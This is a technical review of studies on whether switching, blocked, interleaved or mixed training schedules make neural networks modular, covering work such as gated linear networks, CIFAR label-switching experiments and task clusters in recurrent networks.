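A reader of the project's posts tried a small version of the experiment, using ordinary network training instead of evolution. The input was two MNIST digits, x and y, side by side, and the last layer before the output had only two units. In the fixed condition, the target was x + y for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). In the switching condition, the target was ax + by, where a and b were random non-zero integers between −8 and 8, redrawn every 10 epochs. For the last 10 epochs, a and b were both 1, so both networks finished on the same task.

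The experimenter kept one digit fixed, replaced the other with random alternatives, and measured how far the network's activity moved. For two activity vectors v and w, the dependence score was

$$\frac{\|v-w\|}{\sqrt{\|v\|\,\|w\|}}$$

If a network had a separate part for each digit, changing one digit wouldn't affect the activity in the other digit's part, so the score should be lower. Over about four random seeds, the score averaged 0.68 with the fixed target (with a spread of about 0.02) and 0.55 with changing coefficients (with a spread of about 0.05). The average for changing coefficients leaves out one or two runs in which the network failed to predict anything.

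Switching seems to have had an effect, but perhaps not on modularity. The experimenter was right to be dissatisfied with the score. Rotating the activity space changes neither lengths nor distances, so hidden units that carry x and y get the same score as hidden units that carry x + y and x − y. The score can also fall without any separation, because a lot of constant activity that responds to neither digit makes v and w longer without changing the distance between them.

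The comparison is also uneven because a network trained on x + y needs only the sum, whereas one trained with changing coefficients has to keep track of both digits. Similarly, in the linear model, a second goal made the matrix modular by supplying missing data, and the timing of the goals didn't matter. A fixed target of 10x + y would be a fairer control, because it also depends on each digit separately.

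There was no mixed condition. The simplest one, giving each example its own a and b without showing them to the network, would have failed. Positive and negative coefficients are equally likely, so the average of ax + by over all the coefficients is zero, and a network trained to minimize squared error would learn to output zero whatever the digits were. A workable mixed condition would give the network a and b as a context cue, or train it to output x and y separately.

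### Switching the labels on photographs

Two papers from 2020 tested switching on larger networks. In *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals*, Chen and Murata trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. One goal was to recognise airplanes and another was to recognise ships. Only the labels changed between goals, so the right answer for a picture of an airplane was "yes" in one block and "no" in the next. The network had no cue to show which goal applied, so the goals conflicted in the same way as in the retina task.

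After 600 epochs of switching, Chen and Murata trained the network on airplanes again. Its accuracy reached 96.5 per cent within a few epochs, sooner than that of a network trained only on ships. Answering "no" to every picture would give 90 per cent. Because the ship network had never trained on airplanes, the comparison shows that earlier practice has a lasting effect, but not that switching is a better way to learn both goals.

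Chen and Murata's longest blocks happen to allow a more useful comparison, between training on each goal once and returning to it. They tried blocks of 1 to 100 epochs and sets of two to ten goals, and ended each run at the first complete round of goals after epoch 600. With 100-epoch blocks and seven or more goals, each goal therefore had exactly one block, which is one-pass blocked training, and relearning slowed down. With five goals, each goal had two blocks and relearning was still fast. Larger sets also leave a longer gap since the last airplane block, so the return of old goals may not be the only reason for the difference.

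Chen and Murata looked for modules by counting small wiring patterns. A "bifan" consists of two units that both connect to the same two others, and a "diamond" runs from one unit through two parallel units to a fourth. Both patterns were more common after switching than after training on one goal, which they took as a sign of modularity. This inference is doubtful because the fully connected version of the six-node network, with a Q of 0, contains two bifans and four diamonds, while the version with two separate chains contains neither.

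The pair's journal article, *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, measures modularity with Q itself. The nodes are the channels of the convolutional layers, and the strength of a link is the variance among the weights of the filter that joins two channels. The task switched between recognising airplanes and trucks every epoch. The switching runs also multiplied every filter weight by 0.99 each epoch, which pushes unused weights towards zero.

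| Training | Filter weights shrunk? | Q |
|---|---|---|
| None (average of ten random networks) | No | 0.142 |
| Airplanes only | No | 0.187 |
| Trucks for 100 epochs, then airplanes for 600 | No | 0.193 |
| One fixed goal | Yes | 0.200 |
| Airplanes and trucks, switching every epoch | Yes | 0.204 |

Switching with shrinkage raised Q by 0.018 over the plain fixed goal, but shrinkage alone accounts for 0.013 of that, leaving less than 0.005 for switching. The one-pass sequence, without shrinkage, was 0.007 above the plain fixed goal, so a single change of goal made at least as much difference as 600 epochs of alternation. The trained networks' scores come from single runs, and none of these small gaps means much by itself.

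The learning rate seems to matter more than the schedule. In the comparison above, the learning rate was 0.07 for airplanes only and 0.1 for switching. The researchers lowered it to 0.01 for a later experiment, and a network with one fixed goal and no shrinkage scored 0.234, higher than both the airplane-and-truck network and a switching network that learned to recognise birds, which scored 0.220. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs, where the scores were 0.198 for a fixed goal, 0.219 for switching, and 0.256 for a fixed goal at the lower learning rate.

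As the number of goals grew from two to eight, Q tended to rise and the networks learned to recognise cats, a new category, more quickly. Supporters of MVG would expect this, but so would anyone who thinks that more labels constrain the network more, as extra goals did in the linear model. Ordinary ten-way classification, with every label available at once, would distinguish the two explanations, but neither paper included it.

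Even the link between Q and re-adaptation is uncertain here. When the researchers kept one goal fixed and shrank only the weights between detected modules, Q rose to between 0.44 and 0.55. These networks learned new categories faster than plain fixed-goal networks, but more slowly than the switching networks, whose Q was less than half as high. Something other than modularity must have helped the switching networks, perhaps just having trained on several different labels. Q also excludes the fully connected layers, which contain about 95 per cent of this network's weights.

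### Mixed training against one-pass blocks

*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, by Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, is the best-documented direct comparison of training schedules. Each image showed a blurred spot at one of 25 positions in a five-by-five grid. Whether accepting the image brought a reward or a penalty depended on the spot's horizontal position in one task and its vertical position in the other. The network had 25 inputs for the image, two for the context cue, 100 hidden units and one output. Each task had its own cue input, which was switched on only during that task.

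Flesch and colleagues trained every network on 10,000 trials, half from each task, using plain SGD and updating the weights after each trial. In the mixed condition, trials from the two tasks came in random order. In the blocked condition, all the trials of one task came before all the trials of the other. They ran each condition 50 times, starting from new random weights each time.

Mixed training led to perfect accuracy on both tasks. About 20 per cent of the hidden units became task-selective, responding to the relevant position in one task but not in the other. The hidden activity for each task varied along a single line, and the two lines were perpendicular. One-pass blocked training produced no task-selective units. The network had forgotten the first task and applied the second task's rule to every image, whatever the cue.

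The cue shifts each hidden unit's input. These units output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose an image contributes 0.6 to a unit, the cue for the horizontal task adds 1, and the cue for the vertical task subtracts 1. The unit then outputs 1.6 in the horizontal task and zero in the vertical one. During mixed training, the weights from the two cues to the hidden units took on opposite signs, so each task's cue switched off units that would have interfered with that task.

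This arrangement is unlikely to form in one-pass training. Throughout the first block, the cue for the second task is zero, so the weights leading from it receive no gradient and keep their small starting values. When the second block begins, the units that learned the first task are still active, and training changes their weights to fit the second task. The cue is constant within each block, and the network can solve the current task without using it.

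This is good evidence that mixed training with a cue can produce specialised units in an ordinary network, without any switching. It's weaker evidence about one-pass training. By the time of the test, the network could do only one task, so it didn't need two sets of units. The specialised units may therefore be missing because of forgetting, and if so, their absence is little evidence of how a network that retained both tasks would be organised. A modified network with an additional learning rule did retain both.

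The learning rates also differed, at 0.2 for mixed training and 0.03 for blocked. That is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the same pattern appeared when Flesch and colleagues retuned the rates and trained on only 200 trials per task. The measures describe activity, so they show functional specialisation but not structural modularity. For the standard network, the experiments also didn't test whether removing the selective units would impair performance on one task but not the other.

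None of this tests MVG, in which old goals keep coming back and the networks have no cue. The missing condition is a network with the same cue trained on many alternating blocks. In the earlier example with one threshold and one cue weight, each return to a task brought the cue weight closer to the value it would reach under mixed training. Repeated blocks might do the same for the weights from the cues here. If so, the contrast depends on whether training returns to old tasks and has little to do with whether the loss changes over time.

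### Blocks that return

Mayo, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Via Interleaving*, trained networks on recurring blocks of two tasks. They split the ten CIFAR-10 categories at random into two groups of five, and each task was to classify the pictures in one group. Both tasks used the same ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, but each had its own output layer. The task signal only selected the output layer, so it never entered the shared layers. No picture belonged to both tasks, so none had two conflicting right answers.

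Block lengths ranged from one to 15 passes through a task's pictures. Two more extreme schedules changed the task with every batch of 512 pictures, which is close to mixed training, or only once, after 90 passes. Mayo and colleagues repeated each simulation 30 times and gave every schedule the same number of passes through each task, so the schedules differed only in order.

Each time a task returned, the network's accuracy on it had fallen, and the drop was larger when the blocks were longer. Accuracy then recovered much faster than it had first risen, and the recoveries became quicker as training went on. When Mayo and colleagues asked other researchers to guess whether the network would ever learn both tasks completely, opinion split about evenly. With 15-pass blocks and enough training, accuracy on the training pictures reached 100 per cent for both tasks, though this took more than twice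 as long as learning either task alone would have. Accuracy on new pictures also kept improving. When the task changed only once, the network forgot the first task.

A block of 15 passes contains about 370,000 training examples, so these networks went long periods without training on one of the tasks and still learned both. Here, a result for one-pass training clearly doesn't hold for switching training.

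Mayo and colleagues did not measure modularity. They argued that switching should separate the knowledge of the two tasks because the tasks push some weights in the same direction and others in opposite directions, while some weights are pushed by only one task. Weights pushed in opposite directions can't contribute much to either task, so the network should come to rely on the others. But weights that both tasks push in the same direction are shared, not separated. Opposing pushes also cancel in mixed training, which adds the two tasks' gradients, so the argument gives no reason to expect more separation from switching than from mixing.

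Faster recovery is not reliable evidence of modules, although MVG predicts it for modular networks. In linear regression with repeated tasks, training starts closer to a solution that suits every task each time a task returns, whether or not that solution is modular. Reptile also finds weights that adapt quickly, with no evidence that those weights are modular. Part of the loss at each switch may also come from the optimiser. When Mayo and colleagues used momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, resetting it at every change of task reduced forgetting.

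This study comes closest to running all the relevant schedules on the same network and data. Removing units from the shared layers of these networks and comparing how much performance drops on each task would directly test whether training in recurring blocks separates the two tasks more than nearly mixed training does.

### More recent comparisons

Most of the schedule comparisons from 2025 and 2026 also measure performance. In *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025), a network learned three robot tasks: pushing, hitting and stacking. It did better when training alternated repeatedly between the tasks than when it went through them only once, in any of the six possible orders. The one-pass results also varied with the order. Alternation is switching training, so the result doesn't show how mixed training would compare.

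Task order also matters within one-pass training. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks did worse when similar tasks followed one another than when tasks with opposite response rules alternated. It attributes this to two similar tasks in a row pushing the network into a narrow region of its activity space, from which it is harder to learn the opposite rule. Each of the four tasks still had a single block, so only the kind of task alternated.

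The label "mixed" can be similarly misleading. *When Context Sticks* (2026) trains transformers, the type of network behind language models, to learn two classes of mathematical functions from examples in their input. Its "mixed" curriculum uses one class for the first half of training and a random mixture of both for the second half. Its "random" curriculum is closer to mixed training, although each batch still comes from a single class. The experiments concern interference between examples in the input and don't test whether the two classes occupy different parts of the network.

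Other experiments start with modules already in place. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) trained networks on task A, then task B, then A again. A network with built-in modules stayed accurate throughout, however similar the tasks were, while the accuracy of an undivided network depended on the similarity of the tasks and the size of its starting weights. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) also built modules into its networks. It trained them on two memory tasks, either together or in alternating phases, and measured how quickly they progressed to harder versions. These experiments can show what modules are good for once a network has them. As in the 2013 retina study, that is a separate question from whether a changing goal would create them.

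The preprint *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* compares the modularity of recurrent networks trained on one cognitive task, several tasks simultaneously, or several tasks incrementally. Training on several tasks made the networks more modular than training on one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Incremental training produced the highest modularity, and those networks also performed better after some of their connections were removed.

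At face value, this favours introducing tasks over time and goes against the contrast Flesch and colleagues found, but an increment may involve more than the tasks. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, did a similar experiment in which the tasks came in random order throughout and the number of connections grew. Some networks of 84 units started with no connections between units and gained ten every 500 batches, up to 800, while others had all 800 from the start. The growing networks had a higher Q under every rule Wu and Gu tried for placing connections.

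The two kinds of network ended with the same number of connections and followed the same task schedule, so neither density nor schedule can explain the difference. Growth alone can therefore raise modularity. Shi and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Wu and others as linking modularity to the growth of connections. Shi and colleagues trained their own networks on every task together from the start, with no sequential condition. Attributing the preprint's result to the order of the tasks would require comparing networks that have all their connections from the beginning and learn the tasks either together or one by one.

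Adding tasks one by one also differs from switching between them if the earlier tasks remain in training. In the gene networks that had to produce several patterns, modularity depended mainly on how many patterns were required at the same time. Introducing the patterns one by one made little difference.

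## Networks with fast-changing parts, where long task blocks help

Under switching training, slow recovery after each switch raises a network's average loss. Suppose the loss jumps to 1 whenever the goal changes and stays there until the network has re-adapted, then drops to 0. If re-adapting takes 10 steps of a 100-step block, the average loss is 0.1. If it takes 50 steps, the average is 0.5, even though both networks end every block with no error. Mixed training has no recovery periods, so recovery speed does not affect its loss.

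A network can recover quickly after each goal switch by changing only a small part of itself and keeping the rest fixed. Evolution can select for quick recovery directly. Gradient descent can't, but it can reach the same arrangement if some parameters change faster than others. Weights only change while there is error left to correct, so if a fast part removes the error first, the slow part hardly changes.

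### A linear network with fast gates

Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied this in a network simple enough to analyse. It has several weight matrices side by side, called students, and each student has a gate, a single adjustable number that multiplies its output:

$$y = \sum_{p} c^p W^p x$$

Here Wᵖ is a student and cᵖ is its gate. For each task, a fixed matrix, the teacher, gives the correct output. The main experiments used two students and two teachers whose outputs for the same input are perpendicular. The tasks alternated in blocks, and the network received no cue about which task was current. The goals therefore conflict, as in the retina task, but they share no sub-tasks, so this isn't MVG.

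Gradient descent trains the weights and the gates together, with separate time constants τ_w and τ_c, where a larger constant means slower change. In the main simulation τ_w was 1.3, τ_c was 0.03 and each block lasted 1 unit of time. For the same gradient, a gate therefore changed about 43 times as fast as a weight. Two penalties also restrict the gates:

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{2}\Big(\sum_p |c^p| - 1\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_p \max(0, -c^p)$$

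The first penalty keeps the sum of the gates' sizes near 1, and the second discourages negative gates. Sandbrink and colleagues based these constraints on biology, where a neuron's firing rate changes faster than its connections, has an upper limit and can't be negative. The penalties don't force the network to use only one student, because two gates of 1/2 satisfy both exactly.

### How the weights come to specialise

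Because the teachers are perpendicular, a plane is enough to show what happens. The first coordinate measures how much of teacher 1 a student contains, and the second how much of teacher 2. Task 1 requires the output y* = (1, 0) and task 2 requires (0, 1). Leaving out the penalties, training follows

$$\tau_w \frac{dw^p}{dt} = c^p\,(y^* - y), \qquad \tau_c \frac{dc^p}{dt} = w^p\cdot(y^* - y)$$

A student learns only to the extent that its gate is open, and the gate opens only if the student's output would move the network's output towards the target.

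Suppose the students have specialised, with w¹ = (1, 0) and w² = (0, 1), and the gates are at (1, 0) for task 1. When task 2 begins, the error is (−1, 1). The gradient pushes the first gate down and the second up by equal amounts, so changing the two gates is enough to solve the new task. If both students are instead at (1, 0), with both gates at 1/2, the same error pushes both gates down. Closing them moves the output towards zero but never towards (0, 1), so the weights have to change, and there are 400 of them in a network with 20 inputs and 10 outputs.

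Specialisation can grow from a small chance difference in the starting weights. If the first student resembles teacher 1 slightly more than the second student does, its gate opens a little further during task 1. The first student then learns more of task 1 than the second, so its gate opens further the next time task 1 returns. As it opens, the penalty on the total closes the other gate. Progress is slow at first because the starting weights are small and each gate changes at a rate proportional to the size of its student's weights.

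In simulations of 20 blocks, averaged over 10 random seeds, both students at first realigned with the current teacher in every block, and the loss became low only near the block's end. Later, each student matched one teacher, and when the teacher switched, the gates changed while the weights hardly moved. The network re-adapted faster as the blocks went on. In a comparison network without the penalties, and with gates as slow as its weights, both students' weights kept changing to fit the new teacher at every switch. Sandbrink and colleagues call the first network's behaviour flexible and the comparison network's forgetful.

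They also worked out how well fast gates protect the students during a switch. Let g be the difference between the gates, and let s measure how specialised the students are, with s = 1 for complete specialisation. Starting from s = g = 1,

$$s = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\tau_c}{2\tau_w}\,(1-g^2)}$$

If the gates were as slow as the weights, s would fall to 0.71 halfway through the switch, when the gates are equal and g = 0. With the time constants of the main simulation, s falls only to 0.99. The formula leaves out a drift of both students towards the current teacher, which matters more when the gates are fast.

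### Why longer blocks help here

Sandbrink and colleagues varied the block length while keeping the total training time fixed, so longer blocks meant fewer switches. Specialisation, measured by how closely the students as a set matched the teachers, increased with longer blocks, faster gates and stronger penalties. In the 2009 linear model, by contrast, longer blocks never made the matrix more modular.

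It isn't obvious why block length should matter, since an equally long block of the other task might simply undo each block's effect. To first order in block length, it does. A second-order effect remains. Let e be the error in the first coordinate minus the error in the second, which changes sign at every switch. If the gates are equal when a block of length E begins, their difference grows to about s·e·t/τ_c after a time t. The student with the more open gate then learns faster, and over the block s increases by about

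$$\frac{s\,e^2E^2}{4\,\tau_c\tau_w}$$

The square removes the sign of e, so blocks of both tasks push in the same direction. The number of blocks of length E that fit in a fixed training time is proportional to 1/E, but the gain from each block is proportional to E², so the total gain is proportional to E.

Sandbrink and colleagues offer this calculation as a qualitative explanation, and the simulations are better evidence. The calculation assumes that the gates are equal again at the start of each block. If their difference carried over in full, the next block would begin by undoing the gain. It also assumes blocks much shorter than τ_c, but the blocks in the main simulation were about 33 times τ_c.

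They did not report a run on fully shuffled data. But very short blocks act like mixed training, and the gain disappears as the block length approaches zero. The same result follows directly from the averaged loss. Without a cue, the best constant output is (1/2, 1/2). Two specialised students at (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce it with both gates at 1/2, and so do two identical students at (1/2, 1/2). Both networks have the same loss and zero average gradient, so mixed training does not favour the specialised one.

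Long blocks also help this model because recent errors then indicate which task it is on. If the task has stayed the same for 500 examples, gates that suited the last few will probably suit the next one. In shuffled data, the last example doesn't help predict the next task. A task cue in the input would remove this advantage, and mixed training with a cue did produce specialised units in the standard network of Flesch and colleagues. Long blocks therefore help partly because the input lacks a cue.

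### Taking the constraints away

The main comparison network lacked both the penalties and the fast gates, so it can't show which mattered. Other simulations by Sandbrink and colleagues changed them more selectively.

| Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Slow gates, no penalties | Forgetful |
| Fast gates, no penalties | Forgetful |
| Gates and weights with equal time constants, penalty on total gate size only | Students specialise (one seed) |
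| Four students for two tasks | Several students share each task, unless large weights also carry a cost |
| Two ordinary layers without separate students, the second fast and penalised | First layer specialises, second layer acts as gates |

Fast gates were therefore not enough without the penalties, because one student could hold the sum of the two teachers and the other their difference. Gates of (1/2, 1/2) would then give teacher 1, and gates of (1/2, −1/2) would give teacher 2. The six-node network had the same ambiguity. The penalty on total size allows this solution, but the penalty on negative gates rules it out. Positive gates still allow some mixing. For example, students at (2, −1) and (−1, 2) produce task 1 with gates of 2/3 and 1/3.

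The unequal time constants matter less than they seem to. A gate multiplies a whole matrix, so its gradient sums contributions from every independent dimension of the task, while the gradient of a single weight does not. In a task with ten independent dimensions, a gate can therefore change much faster than the weights even at the same learning rate. This may be why the students specialised in the run with equal time constants, although one seed is weak evidence.

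The two-layer network is the most informative case because every hidden unit connected to every output. Its second layer learned six times as fast as its first. After training, single large weights in the second layer switched first-layer units on for one task and off for the other. The designers still chose which layer would be fast and which penalties it would have, though they no longer supplied separate students. The same network stayed forgetful without those penalties.

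Sandbrink and colleagues also added two students to a convolutional network they had already trained on handwritten digits. One task used the usual labels and the other a rearranged set. After the first few switches, the network with fast gates recovered its accuracy quickly each time, while the comparison network had to keep relearning the tasks. Because most of the gated network's features came from ordinary training beforehand, the experiment shows that fast gates can organise a final layer but doesn't show that switching tasks can organise a whole deep network.

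### A task signal that fades slowly

Long blocks can also do better than mixing for a different reason. People judged pictures of trees more accurately after practising two rules in separate blocks than after practising them intermixed, but a standard neural network did the opposite. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch and colleagues modified that network to match the human result.

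The first modification made the context cue "sluggish". In place of the current cue xₜ, the network received a running average,

$$\bar{x}_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\,\bar{x}_{t-1}$$

where α sets how much carries over from earlier trials. With α = 0.9, the current trial contributes only a tenth of the signal. In mixed training, most of the signal therefore reflects whichever tasks came up recently, and it says little about the present one. In blocked training, the old task's share falls below 1 per cent within 50 trials of the switch.

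Flesch and colleagues tried 20 values of α between 0 and 0.95 under mixed training, where raising α is much like making the cue unreliable. As α rose, accuracy fell and fewer units became task-selective. The network moved from separate rules for the two tasks to a single compromise rule, which worked best on images that required the same answer in both.

A sluggish cue makes mixed training worse but doesn't stop blocked training from causing forgetting. The second modification addressed that. After each gradient step, the program applied a Hebbian update, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. For the weights w from the inputs to a hidden unit, the update was

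$$\Delta w = \eta\, h\,(x - w\,h)$$

where x is the input, h is the hidden unit's response before any cut-off at zero, and η is the step size. The term containing h² keeps the weights from growing without limit. Over time, this rule makes the weights follow the direction in which the inputs vary most. Here, that direction was the difference between the two cues, so the two cue weights took on opposite signs, as they had in the standard network under mixed training. Gradient descent on the second task then left the first task's units alone.

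The modified network kept its accuracy on the first task after learning the second. When Flesch and colleagues combined both modifications and made the cue very sluggish, 41.3 per cent of the hidden units were task-selective after blocked training, whereas 99.4 per cent were task-agnostic after mixed training. This is the reverse of the standard network's result, so the learning rule and the cue can determine which schedule produces more specialisation.

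These experiments used one-pass blocked training, so they don't test re-adaptation. Longer blocks made the modified network forget more, but even with blocks twice as long, it outperformed the network without the Hebbian step. Blocks helped because mixing tasks made the cue less distinct, not because more time on one task improved specialisation.

The method also relied on manual adjustments by its designers, who carefully tuned the learning rates of the two updates. From the second task onwards, they also shifted the cue values so that the first task's cue became negative, which in effect suppressed what the network had learned for task 1. When they used pictures of trees, the cue was no longer the largest source of variation, so they had to restrict the Hebbian step to the cue's weights.

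### Learning in the weights and learning from context

The fast-changing part can be something other than trainable parameters. A transformer can also adapt to examples in its context window, the input available to it at one time, while its weights stay fixed. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) compared this in-context learning with ordinary learning, which changes the weights.

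In their first task, each item had two features with eight possible values each, and belonged to one of two categories. In the rule-like version, one feature determined the category. In the "rotated" version, both features mattered. The network studied 32 of the 64 items and then classified the rest. "Blocked" meant that the network studied all the items from one category before those from the other, so blocking changed the order of the examples but not the goal.

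A transformer that started from random weights learned better from shuffled items, because with blocks it forgot the first category while learning the second. Russin and colleagues then trained transformers on 12,000 small rule-like tasks, with each task's study items in blocks within the input. These networks could then solve a new task from its examples with their weights frozen, and did better when the examples came in blocks. The networks had little success with the rotated version. When Russin and colleagues let the weights change as well, the networks learned that version too, but shuffling again worked better.

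Their second task came from an experiment with people. Participants learned where combinations of five colours and five animals belonged on a grid, with colour setting one coordinate and animal the other. They studied nine combinations, then had to place the remaining 16. When the examples sharing one colour came in one block and those sharing one animal came in another, 47 of 58 people generalised correctly, compared with 36 of 60 when the examples were shuffled. Transformers trained on similar tasks also generalised better with blocked examples.

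Two older language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, also did better with blocked examples, although nobody had trained them on this task. Russin and colleagues suggest that writers tend to put related examples together, so models trained on text learn to use that order. In the small transformers, they confirmed that the advantage came from the blocks in the training tasks. Blocking can therefore help in-context learning, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

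The two kinds of learning interact much as gates and weights do. If the network can solve a task from context, it makes few errors and its weights change little. To test this, Russin and colleagues randomly blocked the network's attention to some of the examples. The network then learned more slowly and made more errors, which led to larger weight updates. Later, when the examples were no longer in the input, it remembered the answers better.

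Mixed training, like switching training, can reward quick adaptation. Russin and colleagues' 12,000 tasks formed one fixed training set with an unchanging loss. The networks still learned to adapt quickly within an input, because each input contained a run of examples from a single task and the next input could contain a different one. Russin and colleagues didn't test whether different tasks used different units, and they describe their networks as having no built-in modularity.

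*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) adapts language models by improving the prompt (the fast part) and the weights (the slow part) together. On HoVer-hard, a set of claims to verify, the combination solved 21.2 per cent of problems at the first attempt, compared with 11.6 per cent for the trained weights alone and 10.6 per cent for the improved prompts alone. On mathematics problems, nearly all the improvement came from the weights, which raised the score from 20.0 to 47.2 per cent, so a fast part doesn't always do most of the adapting.

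### How far this supports Kashtan and Alon

One of Sandbrink and colleagues' simulations closely resembles MVG. The tasks were the sums A + B, A + C and B + C of three perpendicular teachers, so each pair of tasks shared one component. A network with three students could have given each task its own student without incurring either penalty. Instead, each student learned one component, and the gates combined the students in pairs. In this simulation, changing goals that shared sub-tasks did lead to modules for those sub-tasks, most likely for the reason Kashtan and Alon had in mind.

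Networks with fast, penalised gates were also tested on new goals. After training on A, B and C separately, they learned the sums much faster than networks without the penalties. When each output had its own gate, they also adapted quickly to tasks that took some outputs from one teacher and some from another.

These simulations don't show that switching creates the division between fast and slow parts. Kashtan and Alon started with circuits and networks that had no component for selecting among others. Sandbrink and colleagues started with gates, or with a fast, penalised layer that could act as gates, and switching influenced what the network used them for. Networks trained on the same schedule without these constraints stayed forgetful. This might also help explain why the 2022 replication, whose networks had no part designed to change faster than the rest, found no modularity under switching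 goals.

The difference is smaller than it seems, though. In a logic circuit, a change that needs two mutations will usually appear sooner than one that needs ten, even if every gate mutates at the same rate. A small combining part therefore changes quickly in practice, much as a gate that controls a whole matrix changes quickly at an ordinary learning rate. But the circuit can benefit only once it has such a part, and the gated model doesn't explain how one would first arise.

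A direct comparison suggests that giving a network the task's identity can matter more than switching tasks. *Gradient-based inference of abstract task representations for generalization in neural networks* (Hummos, del Río and colleagues, 2024) describes recurrent networks of 100 units trained to predict a series of numbers whose average alternated between 0.2 and 0.8 in blocks of 20 to 50 steps. Some networks also received an input that identified the current task. Their units separated into groups for the two averages, while the groups overlapped throughout training in networks without that input. Both kinds of network trained on switching tasks, so switching can't explain the difference. The networks with a task input could also re-adapt while their weights were frozen, by adjusting only that input.

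Old goals must also return for stored solutions to help. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) gave simulated agents a set of stored task structures and counted the steps they needed to reach 95 per cent of the best possible reward rate. These agents needed far fewer steps than agents without the stored set when earlier structures returned, but had no advantage when every structure was new.

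Several recent models have even more of their structure built in. Njupoun, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning*, gave each layer of a network several subnetworks with fast gates. They trained the network on one pair of handwritten digits after another, without returning to earlier pairs. At the end, its accuracy on the earlier pairs was 97.8 per cent, compared with 30.1 per cent for ordinary training and 45.6 per cent for a method that protects important weights. The gated network set its gates from labelled examples before each test, which probably accounts for part of the gap. It also reached 95.6 per cent on new pairings of the same digits when its weights were frozen and only the gates could change.

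A network with built-in modules may still not keep its tasks separate. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) compared networks with the same recurrent wiring, which consisted of two unconnected modules. Sending each task's input only to its own module reduced interference more than sending every input to both.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether the order of training can separate tasks in a plain transformer, with no gates and no specially fast layer. A two-layer network had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, and four examples in the input showed which one to copy. The balanced schedule kept both tasks equally common throughout, as in mixed training, while the imbalanced schedule moved gradually from 90 per cent copy-last to an even split.

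All 100 networks with the imbalanced schedule learned to handle new strings, but only 22 of 100 with the balanced schedule did. In the imbalanced networks, disabling the second layer's attention cut accuracy on copy-first to 2 per cent and left copy-last at 99 per cent. In the 22 successful balanced networks, it cut accuracy on both tasks, to 52 and 43 per cent. Other tests showed that copy-last in the imbalanced networks relied mainly on the feed-forward part of the same layer. When Bruijns and colleagues then trained the networks to refuse one task, the balanced networks often refused the other as well, while the imbalanced networks seldom did.

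This is good evidence that a changing mixture can separate two tasks without built-in gates, but not evidence for selection by repeated re-adaptation, because the mixture drifted only once, in one direction, and neither task ever disappeared. The result may be due only to the imbalanced networks learning the tasks one after the other while the balanced networks learned them together. Moving the mixture back and forth many times, with the same total amount of each task, would show whether repeated change has any further effect.

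## When mixed training on several tasks produces specialised units

A network can develop task-selective units even if the proportions of its tasks never change. Flesch and colleagues' networks did so when trials from both tasks came in random order throughout training. But other networks trained on a constant mixture use the same units for every task and may perform just as well. A constant mixture can make tasks interfere with one another, but networks can remove this interference without forming modules.

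### Three ways to relieve interference

Suppose every example contains two numbers, x and y, each of which is 1 or −1 at random. Task 1 is to report x and task 2 is to report y. If the network has only one hidden unit, h = ux + vy, and gives h as its answer to both tasks, the average squared errors are

$$L_1 = (u-1)^2 + v^2, \qquad L_2 = u^2 + (v-1)^2$$

Task 1 pulls u towards 1 and v towards 0, and task 2 pulls each weight the other way. With equal shares of both tasks, training settles at u = v = 1/2, where each task still has an error of 1/2. Training stops there because the two tasks' gradients are nonzero but equal and opposite.

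A second hidden unit can remove the conflict. One unit can carry x and the other y, so that each task has its own unit. Alternatively, both units can contribute to both tasks, with one carrying x + y and the other x − y. The fully connected six-node network does this, which keeps x and y in perpendicular directions of its activity space.

Tasks that depend on the same information can also share a representation. If task 2 required −x instead of y, one hidden unit carrying x would serve both tasks, with output weights of opposite sign. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, W. Jeffrey Johnston and Stefano Fusi report a similar result with larger sets of tasks. Training on these tasks led their networks to represent the underlying variables in a form that let them learn new tasks from few examples.

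Only separate units count as modules. All three arrangements can reduce the loss to zero, so you can't tell from a low loss which one a network uses. A network can also combine them. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that each learned five choice tasks together. The networks used a common representation for four of the tasks, with activity in largely overlapping subspaces. Activity during the fifth task, which required working memory for a sequence, lay in a nearly perpendicular subspace.

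### Clusters in recurrent networks

In 2019, neuroscientists trained a recurrent network of 256 units on 20 cognitive tasks. They mixed trials from all the tasks in random order and included a context cue in the input to indicate the current task. After training, the units formed about 15 clusters. Units in the same cluster responded mainly in the same few tasks, and removing a cluster mostly impaired performance on those tasks.

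The clusters often corresponded to a step that several tasks shared. For example, one cluster was used in tasks that required comparing a stimulus with a remembered one and also in tasks that required judging visible stimuli. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) overstates the separation when it summarises the result as subsets of neurons that each engage in only one task. It also cites a 2022 result with a clearer split, in which image networks trained on both faces and objects developed a separate subnetwork for each.

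But clusters didn't appear in every kind of recurrent network. The researchers trained 256 networks with different settings, and the function that turned a unit's total input into its output had the largest effect on the number of clusters. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its total input if positive and zero otherwise, and a softplus unit uses a smooth version of the same function. More than 80 per cent of networks with either type of unit had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of networks whose units levelled off at high input, as tanh units do, had only two, the smallest number the method could return. The researchers had no explanation for the difference.

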